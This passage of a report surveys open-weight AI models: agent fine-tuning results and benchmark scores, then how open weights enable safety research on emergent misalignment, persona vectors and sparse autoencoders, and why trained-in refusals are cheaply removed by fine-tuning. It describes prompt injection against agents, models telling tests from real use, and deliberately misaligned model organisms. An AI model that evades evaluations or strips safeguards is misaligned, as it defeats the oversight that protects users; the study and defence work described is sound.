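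Liu and colleagues were surprised that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than the 13-billion one, and suggested that Meta had not pretrained it enough. But in the fine-tuning results below, the larger model scored almost twice as high as the smaller one in unfamiliar environments after the same agent training, so it probably had abilities that its chat training had not made usable for agent work.

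### Fine-tuning Llama 2 on agent transcripts

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4, with some help from GPT-3.5, attempt tasks in six of the AgentBench environments. They started with about 35,000 task instructions and kept 1,866 transcripts, which were nearly all completely successful and included the reasoning behind each action. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat models on a mixture of 20% agent transcripts and 80% ordinary ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The scores below are scaled similarly to AgentBench's but are not directly comparable with them.

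| Model | Six environments used in training | Six new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before and after | 0.19 → 1.96 | 0.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 13B, before and after | 0.20 → 2.11 | 0.49 → 0.78 |
| Llama 2 70B, before and after | 0.27 → 2.55 | 0.51 → 1.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 2.75 | 2.13 |

The gains were very large in familiar environments, where the 70-billion-parameter model went from 6% to 86% on household tasks, above GPT-4's 78%. In new environments, the transcripts contributed little to the smaller models' gains. Training on the ordinary conversations alone brought the 7-billion model to 0.64 and the 13-billion one to 0.81, about the same as the full mixture. Only the largest model clearly benefited from the transcripts, scoring 1.40 with them and 0.98 without. Training the 7-billion model on transcripts alone reduced its score in new environments to 0.09,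 well below its score before this training.

Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, studied a narrower task, answering HotpotQA questions with a Google search tool. They fine-tuned models on 500 successful GPT-4 transcripts, mostly with low-rank adaptation. This raised Llama 2 7B's score from 14.8% to 26.2% and Llama 2 13B's from 21.2% to 34.4%, while GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt scored 31.4%. Full fine-tuning raised the 7B model's score to 30.2% but needed four data-centre GPUs instead of one consumer card.

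The Llama models could not even learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200 transcripts. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) later tried the same method with fewer examples. Fine-tuning on 162 HotpotQA examples produced a worse agent than prompting with six examples, but fine-tuning on 283 examples from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, produced a better one. The amount of data an agent needs evidently depends on the task.

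Chen and colleagues tested robustness and transfer on GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune, so these results may not hold for Llama 2. When the search tool returned nothing half the time, the prompted agent's score fell from 31.4% to 20.8%, while the fine-tuned agent's fell only from 39.2% to 33.6%. GPT-4's transcripts showed what it did after failed searches, which probably helped. Fine-tuning also improved results on another set of multi-step questions, from 40.8% to 44.0%, but hardly helped with yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

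### Models built for agent work

Developers now do much of this training themselves before release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens, enough for a very long agent history. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published the weights along with tools for running agents at scale.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much a model can gain from further training. According to *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from training after that. Z.ai reports a 50% improvement on its own private coding test. The model has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which also reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking skills.

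Meta's Muse Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta trained it first on data generated by the company's larger closed models, then on long prompts and reasoning, and finally on agent work. Meta also trained it to retry failed tasks.

Scores for these models are hard to compare when each developer uses its own framework, because a better framework can raise a score by itself. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives results from a test in which the company runs every model in the same framework, Stirrup. The test, GDPval-AA v2, consists of realistic office work, and the scores are Elo ratings, as in chess, with a human baseline of 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is $d$ points ahead should win a share

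$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of direct comparisons.

| Model | Weights | Parameters | GDPval-AA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | Open | 27 billion | 1141 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | Not disclosed | 1141 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 1 trillion | 1004 |
| Muse Glimmer | Open | 30 billion | 953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 31 billion | 811 |

The Gemma figure comes from Hugging Face, which repeats published scores. An open model that fits on one GPU tied with Flash-Lite, a closed model that is among Google's cheaper ones, not its best. Muse Glimmer was 188 points behind both, so its work should lose about three in four comparisons with either. Muse Glimmer did better on a test of using a bank's software tools, where Artificial Analysis measured it at 24%, against 18% for Flash-Lite and 17% for Qwen. Even 24% is low for an agent that would handle customers' accounts.

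Kimi K3 competes with stronger closed models, according to results that Mozilla collected and describes as mostly run by vendors. K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of fixing real software problems, it scored 81.2 against 86.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but it led on online research and spreadsheets. Fable 5 was 92 points ahead on GDPval-AA v2, which implies that Fable 5 would win about 63% of comparisons between the two.

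Moonshot AI also ran its own test, giving each model up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of GPU code. K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a third party ran Fable 5, and a fallback model may have handled some of its requests. Some of the code implemented KDA, an attention design that K3 uses, which may have given K3 an advantage. These comparisons date from the summer, and both sides have since released newer models. Artificial Analysis put Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of its general index in late October.

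Another way to compare agents is by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Using data from the evaluation group METR, Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months on this measure. It also estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, a length known as its 50% horizon. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks under eight hours. This conclusion is too generous for work that has to be reliable. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 94% of one-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

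### Who uses open models

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes usage rankings. According to Mozilla's account of these rankings, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, ending Google's 51-week lead.

These figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or that run models on their own machines. People who use a routing service are also more likely to compare prices, which favours open models. The rankings count all text requests, whether or not an agent sent them, so they are good evidence that many developers find open models adequate but weak evidence of open models' share of all agent work.

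### What builders gain and what they take on

An agent often reads far more private material than a chatbot, since it may search a whole mailbox or code repository. A builder who has the weights can keep all of that material in-house. Meta reports running Muse Spark Open as an agent entirely on two desktop computers, where it fixed bugs in a phone app and edited video. Meta gives no success rates for these tasks.

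A builder who holds the weights also knows that the model will not change without warning. This matters more for agents than for chat, because other software has to parse the model's output, and a slight difference in how it writes a tool call can break a working process. With fixed weights, the builder can test the whole agent once and retest only after changing something.

Having the weights can lower the cost of each step an agent takes, partly because a fine-tuned model needs a shorter prompt. In Chen and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 9.0 because its prompt no longer included worked examples. Open weights also give some protection against price rises. When DeepSeek more than doubled its price for generated text in August 2026, users of its open models could look for another host.

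Someone has to provide the hardware to run an open model. Muse Glimmer takes up about 60 GB at 16 bits, which fits on one H100 GPU, or 18 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a high-end laptop or gaming card. According to Hugging Face, fine-tuning it requires at least one H100 with low-rank adaptation and at least eight for full fine-tuning. Renting an H100 costs $192 a day whether or not it is in use, so an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day costs 19 cents a step, and one that takes 20,000 costs about a cent a step.

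Agents are hard to secure because they read web pages and emails written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them. This is called prompt injection. In published results listed by Hugging Face, such attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% against Qwen3.6 27B. Qwen, the most vulnerable of the three, also had the best office-work score. Builders can limit the damage by restricting what an agent's tools can do, for instance by requiring a person to approve every order.

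The builder also has to monitor the agent, because the model's developer isn't watching for misuse. At a minimum, that means recording each tool call and its result. The builder can later use these records to train a cheaper model.

### Whether small models are enough

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, argues that small models can handle most of the calls an agent makes. It defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters.

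Belcak and colleagues observe that agents use only a narrow part of what a large model can do. In most calls, the model interprets a command, fills in a tool's inputs or summarises a result, in the same format each time. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. To switch an agent to small models, they suggest recording its calls, removing private information, grouping similar calls and fine-tuning a small model for each group. They consider 10,000 to 100,000 examples enough.

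One objection to using small models in agents is that a larger model of the same generation usually understands language better, even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can make up the difference, and that agents already break hard problems into simple parts. But breaking down the problem may be the step that most needs a large model. They partly accept this, since they recommend mixing small and large models where a task needs general reasoning. They also concede that large models may be cheaper in practice, because a general model with thousands of customers is always in use while a specialised one may sit idle.

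"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could reliably handle 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT (which imitates a software company), 40% in Open Operator (which automates workflows), and 70% in Cradle (which operates ordinary computer programs). These estimates come from considering what each agent uses its model for, not from replacing the model and measuring the results.

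Even if the estimates are right, moving a large share of calls to a small model could make the agent much less reliable. Suppose an agent takes twenty steps and sends twelve of them to a model that costs a twentieth as much. If every step cost the same before, the total cost falls by 57%. But if the large model gets each step right 99% of the time and the small one 97%, the chance of completing the task falls from 82% to 64%. The cost per completed task is still 45% lower, provided that failed tasks are easy to detect and harmless to repeat. The heat pump company might accept this trade-off for sorting old job notes but not for ordering parts.

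The collapse in Llama 2 7B's performance after training only on agent transcripts suggests that specialised models also need safeguards against unfamiliar requests. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) proposes using small models by default and passing the hardest cases to a large one, including safety-critical judgments and work that draws on very long texts. For this to work, the system must be able to identify which cases are hard.

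The 2026 results strengthen the case for small models somewhat. Qwen3.6 27B, which can run on a powerful personal computer when compressed, beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 by 137 points in Artificial Analysis's common framework. Better training can evidently outweigh size. But Muse Glimmer, which is about as large as Qwen, still scored below the human baseline. Small models look like a sound choice for frequent steps that software can check. To test whether they suffice for most agent work, someone still needs to replace the models in working agents with small ones and count the completed tasks.

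### Why fewer open models reach production

In a 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Yet open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The survey covered all uses of AI models, not only agents.

Mozilla attributes the gap to tools rather than the models' abilities. Only 17% of respondents named poor performance as a challenge, fewer than named computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) or the difficulty of deployment (23%). Mozilla also argues that budgets are not the problem, because large companies do better than small ones at getting closed models into production but have no such advantage with open models. That argument is hard to reconcile with computing costs being the most common complaint.

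Open models are free to download, so developers may try them in more projects that they never intend to launch, which could explain some of the gap. Respondents reported an average of 5.1 uses for open models and 4.6 for closed ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Where hosting is the obstacle, a developer can rent an open model from a hosting company but still has to test, secure and monitor the agent.

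## What open weights allow safety researchers to do

A safety researcher who downloads an open-weight model can record and alter its internal calculations, and can deliberately retrain copies of it to misbehave.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods for testing AI systems by the level of access each method needs. The table adapts this scheme, with a safety question for each level.

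| Access | What it adds | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending prompts and reading answers | Does the model help with a given set of dangerous requests? |
| Output probabilities | The probability of any possible answer | Has fine-tuning made a harmful answer more likely, even if the model hasn't given it yet? |
| Activations | Recording and changing the vectors inside the model | Does the model keep track of the user's politics, which it would need in order to pander to them? |
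| Gradients | How the output responds to a tiny change in an input or vector | What is the most damaging prompt an automated search can find? |
| Retraining | Changing the weights | Does a dangerous ability remain underneath the refusals? |
| Training data and checkpoints | The text the model learned from, and snapshots of its weights along the way | When did a harmful trait appear, and which text produced it? |

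Open weights provide everything except the last row.

A model's outputs can reveal faults, but they are weak evidence that it has none. If 1,000 random prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 harmful answers per million requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

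Output probabilities can reveal a change that does not appear in sampled answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models deliberately trained on harmful advice. For each model, training raised the probability of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one in nine of ten validation pairs.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of activations with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Testers could pose as conservative and liberal users, find no difference in the answers, and still have missed the prompts that produce one. If a classifier could not predict a user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to those politics, although the classifier might be too weak to detect them.

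Gradients make attacks much more efficient because they show which changes to a prompt are most promising. Researchers used an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

### Reading internal representations

In Llama 3.1 8B, each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, but one number rarely corresponds to one concept. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible vectors and fits in more concepts than there are numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. This works because only a few concepts matter for any one token.

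A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak entries to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature. One common version minimises

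$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_0,$$

where the first term is the error in the rebuilt vector and the second counts the features in use. A larger $\lambda$ forces the autoencoder to use fewer features. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

Training autoencoders for a whole model takes a lot of computation and storage. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 of them, covering every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Together the autoencoders have over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3 and about 22 million gigabytes of saved activations. Few universities could afford this, so outside researchers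 benefited from the company publishing the autoencoders as well as the models.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), a group led from Fudan University, also trained autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained two sizes at four points in each of the model's 32 layers, for a total of 256 autoencoders and about 21 million features. The larger autoencoders sometimes separated concepts that the smaller ones merged. For example, one larger autoencoder had a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in a smaller one was a general feature for historical movements. The group checked a sample of features by hand and could find no pattern in about 10% of them.

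To measure how much an autoencoder misses, He and colleagues replaced the model's real activations with the rebuilt ones. In a middle layer, one of the larger autoencoders raised the base model's loss by 0.162, so the model gave the correct next token about 15% less probability on average. The rise was only 0.090 when they used the same autoencoder on the chat version with chat data. Tools built for a base model can therefore still work on a derivative, though they note that chat tasks may simply tolerate more error.

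Google has since extended the project to the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* includes tools for studying refusals, prompts that get around them, and whether a chat model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

Researchers can use these collections for experiments, but not yet as a safety test. Lieberum and colleagues' list of open problems includes detecting such prompts and determining whether the features are the model's "true" concepts.

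### Models deliberately trained to misbehave

Researchers can also create a fault in a model on purpose and compare the faulty copy with the original. They call such copies model organisms, after the animals that biologists use to study disease. The best-known examples show emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not acknowledge the flaws. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the harmful responses included telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating the eradication of humanity. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

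Most studies use eight of these questions and have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence, which leaves out gibberish. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and got 6.6%, consistent with the original result.

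Turner and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study in open models. They released training sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* reports that three models trained on those subjects gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, so researchers who want to know what training changed can examine one direction instead of billions of weights.

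Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this set-up on Qwen2.5-14B with financial advice. In their first test, training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again. Turner and colleagues had reported an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction during training. Rao and colleagues saw one in the first round of training but not in later rounds, so it is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

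Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a direction in a model's activations causes misaligned answers. They calculated the direction by subtracting a Qwen2.5-32B model's average activations during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding this direction to a second model, which shared only its pretraining with the first, produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful material cut that model's rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. The direction is therefore one cause of the misalignment, but not the only one.

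A smaller adapter sometimes caused more misalignment than a larger one. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with a rank-1 adapter, 1.3% with a rank-64 adapter, and almost never with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. But the rank-1 and rank-64 figures each come from a single training run, and the pattern did not appear in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning did cause misalignment when the training data was bad medical advice, with about 22% of answers misaligned.

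A single rate also hides differences between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained matching copies on harmless answers to the same prompts, for a total of 200 fine-tuned models. They used 3,202 test items to test for eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in their mix of these behaviours, so a fix that works on one may not work on another.

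Researchers may be able to anticipate some of the damage from harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

### Measuring and steering character traits

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to make things up, or evil. The method starts from a written definition. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, defines evil as "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same method, which goes roughly like this:

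1. Write instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both, and have another model judge which answers show the trait.
3. Record the model's activations for the two groups of answers.
4. At each layer, subtract the average for the group without the trait, $\bar{h}^-$, from the average for the group with it, $\bar{h}^+$.

The result is a vector $v = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-$. To measure the trait in a new answer, a researcher computes how far the activations point along $v$. To strengthen or weaken it, they change each activation vector $h$ to

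$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

with a positive or negative $\alpha$. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) combines the two, checking whether steering changes the model's decisions, such as how much money it shares in an economic game, as well as its wording. Vectors can also be useful beyond their original purpose. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that ready-made vectors for roles rivalled a purpose-built one at reducing sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models.

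Chen's team also used the vectors to screen training data for examples likely to push a model towards an unwanted trait. To prevent the trait, they add its vector to the model during fine-tuning, which seems counterintuitive. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights, and the vector is removed when training ends.

Drake and Eberstadt's experiments fit this reasoning. When they steered Qwen2.5-32B away from its misaligned direction during training on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it rose from 24% to 50%. Training had presumably compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained once the steering stopped. Researchers needed control over the activations throughout training to discover that this obvious safety measure made the model worse.

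The method works better on some models than on others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a trait that appears as an ordinary character in one model can be linked to safety behaviour in another. The standard method then fails to recover the trait, perhaps because the model won't produce the examples the method needs.

### The argument for open weights

The argument that safety research needs open weights has four premises:

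1. Text alone cannot settle some important safety questions.
2. Settling them takes access to activations, gradients or retraining.
3. People who don't work for a model's developer should be able to do this research.
4. They can get that access only if the developer publishes the weights.

If the research is also meant to make closed models safer, the argument needs a fifth premise, that findings on open models hold for closed ones.

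The first two premises are sound, but they apply to less safety research than they may seem to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends text-only access as the minimum for an audit, because it shows how a system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. A researcher who studies only the weights can miss the effect of filters that a company places around a model. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o without its weights, by using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service and reading the model's answers, though outsiders needed access to model weights to investigate the cause.

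### Whether findings carry over to closed models

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide the most direct comparison. They trained two closed GPT models and two large open Qwen models on the same insecure code, with secure code as a control. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to the usual eight questions for alignment, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Weights | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
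|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect appeared in all four models. The versions fine-tuned on insecure code scored 52, 28, 21 and 30 points lower, respectively, than those fine-tuned on secure code. Secure code also lowered the Qwen scores, so part of their decline comes from fine-tuning in general.

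Costa and Vicente also had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters. Insecure training pushed the answers of all four models towards the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of extreme answers rose from 19% to 73%, against 48% after secure training. To find out why, they recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and calculated how many directions they varied in:

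$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, this comes to 10. The misaligned model used fewer directions than the original or the control, most clearly in the final layers, which suggests that it distinguished less between the characters. The GPT models had the same outward symptom, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same internal change lies behind it.

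Details carry over less well from open models to closed ones. Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning on insecure code did almost no harm to Qwen2.5-32B. But GPT-4.1 lost more than 50 points when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, which Costa and Vicente describe as updating all the weights, so full fine-tuning does not appear to be safer in general. Results differ by model size even within the Qwen2.5 family. A finding on an open model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about closed ones, and researchers can test it cheaply where the developer sells fine-tuning.

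The evidence also doesn't cover closed models near the frontier, since both GPT models in the comparison are old by now. But open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so researchers can work on models that are nearly as capable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on near-frontier models. Many people also use open models directly, so research that makes those models safer is valuable even if none of it carries over to closed models.

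### Leaving the work to the laboratories

Companies that build closed models study them with full access. The Llama Scope paper lists autoencoders with up to 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and up to 16 million for GPT-4. The largest of these had far more features than any in Llama Scope, although the work covered only one layer of each model. A team at OpenAI also found a feature inside GPT-4o that activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and showed that strengthening or suppressing it changes how misaligned the model is. These teams have an advantage in studying the strongest models that outsiders with open models cannot match.

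However, their results are harder to check. Rao and colleagues could find the answer-length problem because they had the training data and could run the experiment themselves. Outsiders have no comparable way to retest a claim about Claude's activations. Companies also decide which results to publish, and Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers have strong incentives to limit outside auditors' access unless the law requires them to grant it. The third premise therefore holds, although laboratories will remain the main source of evidence about their own newest models.

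### Controlled access for outsiders

The fourth premise is the weakest, because a developer can let outsiders experiment on a model without giving them a copy. Researchers send their code to the developer's servers, which run it and return the results, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. In principle, this allows every technique in their scheme that open weights allow, including gradient attacks and fine-tuning, except copying the model.

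The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service based at Northeastern University, shows that remote experiments are practical. A researcher writes code that reads or changes activations at chosen points in a model, and NDIF runs it on shared machines, so researchers don't have to pay for the hardware that very large models need. But NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public, so it has not had to keep them secret.

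A researcher who receives enough intermediate results could reconstruct some of the model's weights, so the developer would have to screen requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes about which requests to allow. They also suggest, as an alternative, bringing auditors into a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors visit the sites they check.

Controlled access is better than studying an open substitute for a question about one particular closed model, because the findings don't have to carry over from a different model. It is less suitable for exploratory work that nobody has yet thought to approve. The developer also chooses who gets access and can end it, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. With open weights, anyone who can pay for the computing can repeat Domingues and colleagues' 200 training runs without asking permission.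 Open weights are the most dependable way to do this research today, but not the only possible one.

### What weights alone cannot answer

A model's final weights give little information about how it developed during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracks the vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy through snapshots of a model's weights saved during pretraining. The vectors changed most early on but kept developing throughout. Like the Olmo study of memorised facts, this work depended on snapshots that few developers publish.

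Without the training data, researchers also cannot check whether it included the questions in a safety test, or trace a harmful behavior to the text that caused it. If two open models respond differently to the same insecure code, the cause could be their size, their design or their pretraining data. The most convincing way to find out is to retrain a model without the suspect text, as some data-filtering experiments have done, but that requires the data, the training code and a much larger budget than fine-tuning does.

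## Why safeguards fail once weights are public, and attempts to make them last

Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it, whether to study its faults or to remove its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate software that runs around the model, and people who run their own copy can leave that software out. Others are trained into the weights and remain there after a download, but more training can undo them. Researchers are trying to make trained-in safeguards last longer, and the most promising approach so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

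### Safeguards around the model and in its weights

The host of a closed model can filter requests and answers, verify its customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns across many requests and ban accounts. All of this depends on controlling the server. A developer can publish its filters along with open weights, and Casper and colleagues consider this valuable in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A business may well want a filter on its own product, but someone who wants harmful answers won't install one.

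*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

Refusals trained into a model are cheap to remove. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2's chat models, including the largest, for under $200 per model. Qi and colleagues found the same year that fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own work may weaken them by accident. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing that year to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. GLM-5.3 has about eleven times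 as many parameters as the largest Llama 2, so the higher cost probably reflects its size more than any improvement in its safeguards.

Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities intact and adds a thin "wrapper" over them, so a little more fine-tuning can bring back suppressed abilities (quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). This fits the LIMA experiment, in which thirteen examples were enough to teach a model to decline many harmful requests, since a habit learned from so little data is also easy to train away.

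### Training a model against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training aims to make the released weights behave well, whatever may happen when someone changes them. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a model stay safe after an attack as well. In outline, their method looks for weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(w))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{keep}}(w).$$

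The simulated attack $a$ is a short run of harmful fine-tuning, and $a(w)$ stands for the weights after that attack. The loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high if the attacked model has recovered the dangerous ability, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages this loss over a set of attacks. The loss $L_{\text{keep}}$ is high if the model has lost its ordinary abilities. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two goals. During training, the software repeatedly attacks a temporary copy of the model, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original so that a similar attack would work less well.

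The method needs a lot of compute because every training step includes a simulated attack. If the attack takes 50 steps, one step of the defence uses roughly as much compute as 50 ordinary training steps. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their own comparisons, partly because they considered it compute-intensive and delicate.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived attacks much longer than the simulated ones. But O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations, by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025), in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly. The protected models also wrote less fluently and lost some unrelated abilities. That damage makes the safety results harder to interpret, because a model that answers everything badly will also do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge.

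Casper and colleagues point out that these methods train against only a narrow range of attacks. A defence that holds under one set of training choices can fail under another, and an attacker who has the weights can keep trying. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of working and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 would succeed 92% of the time. Evaluations should therefore report the best attack testers found, not the average one.

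The same problem affects other defences. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by outsiders the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because a step can use many examples, and at 32 per step, 10,000 examples take only about 310 steps. Several hundred steps is still a short training run. Casper and colleagues suggest defending against more varied attacks or starting the defence during pretraining, but they acknowledge that later training may not be able to remove some knowledge thoroughly.

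### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, removed text on certain topics from the pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. If a model has never learned something, removing its refusals won't recover it, so an attacker has to teach it to the model.

They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons as their test case and built a filter with two stages:

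1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Software then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of them to need a closer look, and these stayed in.
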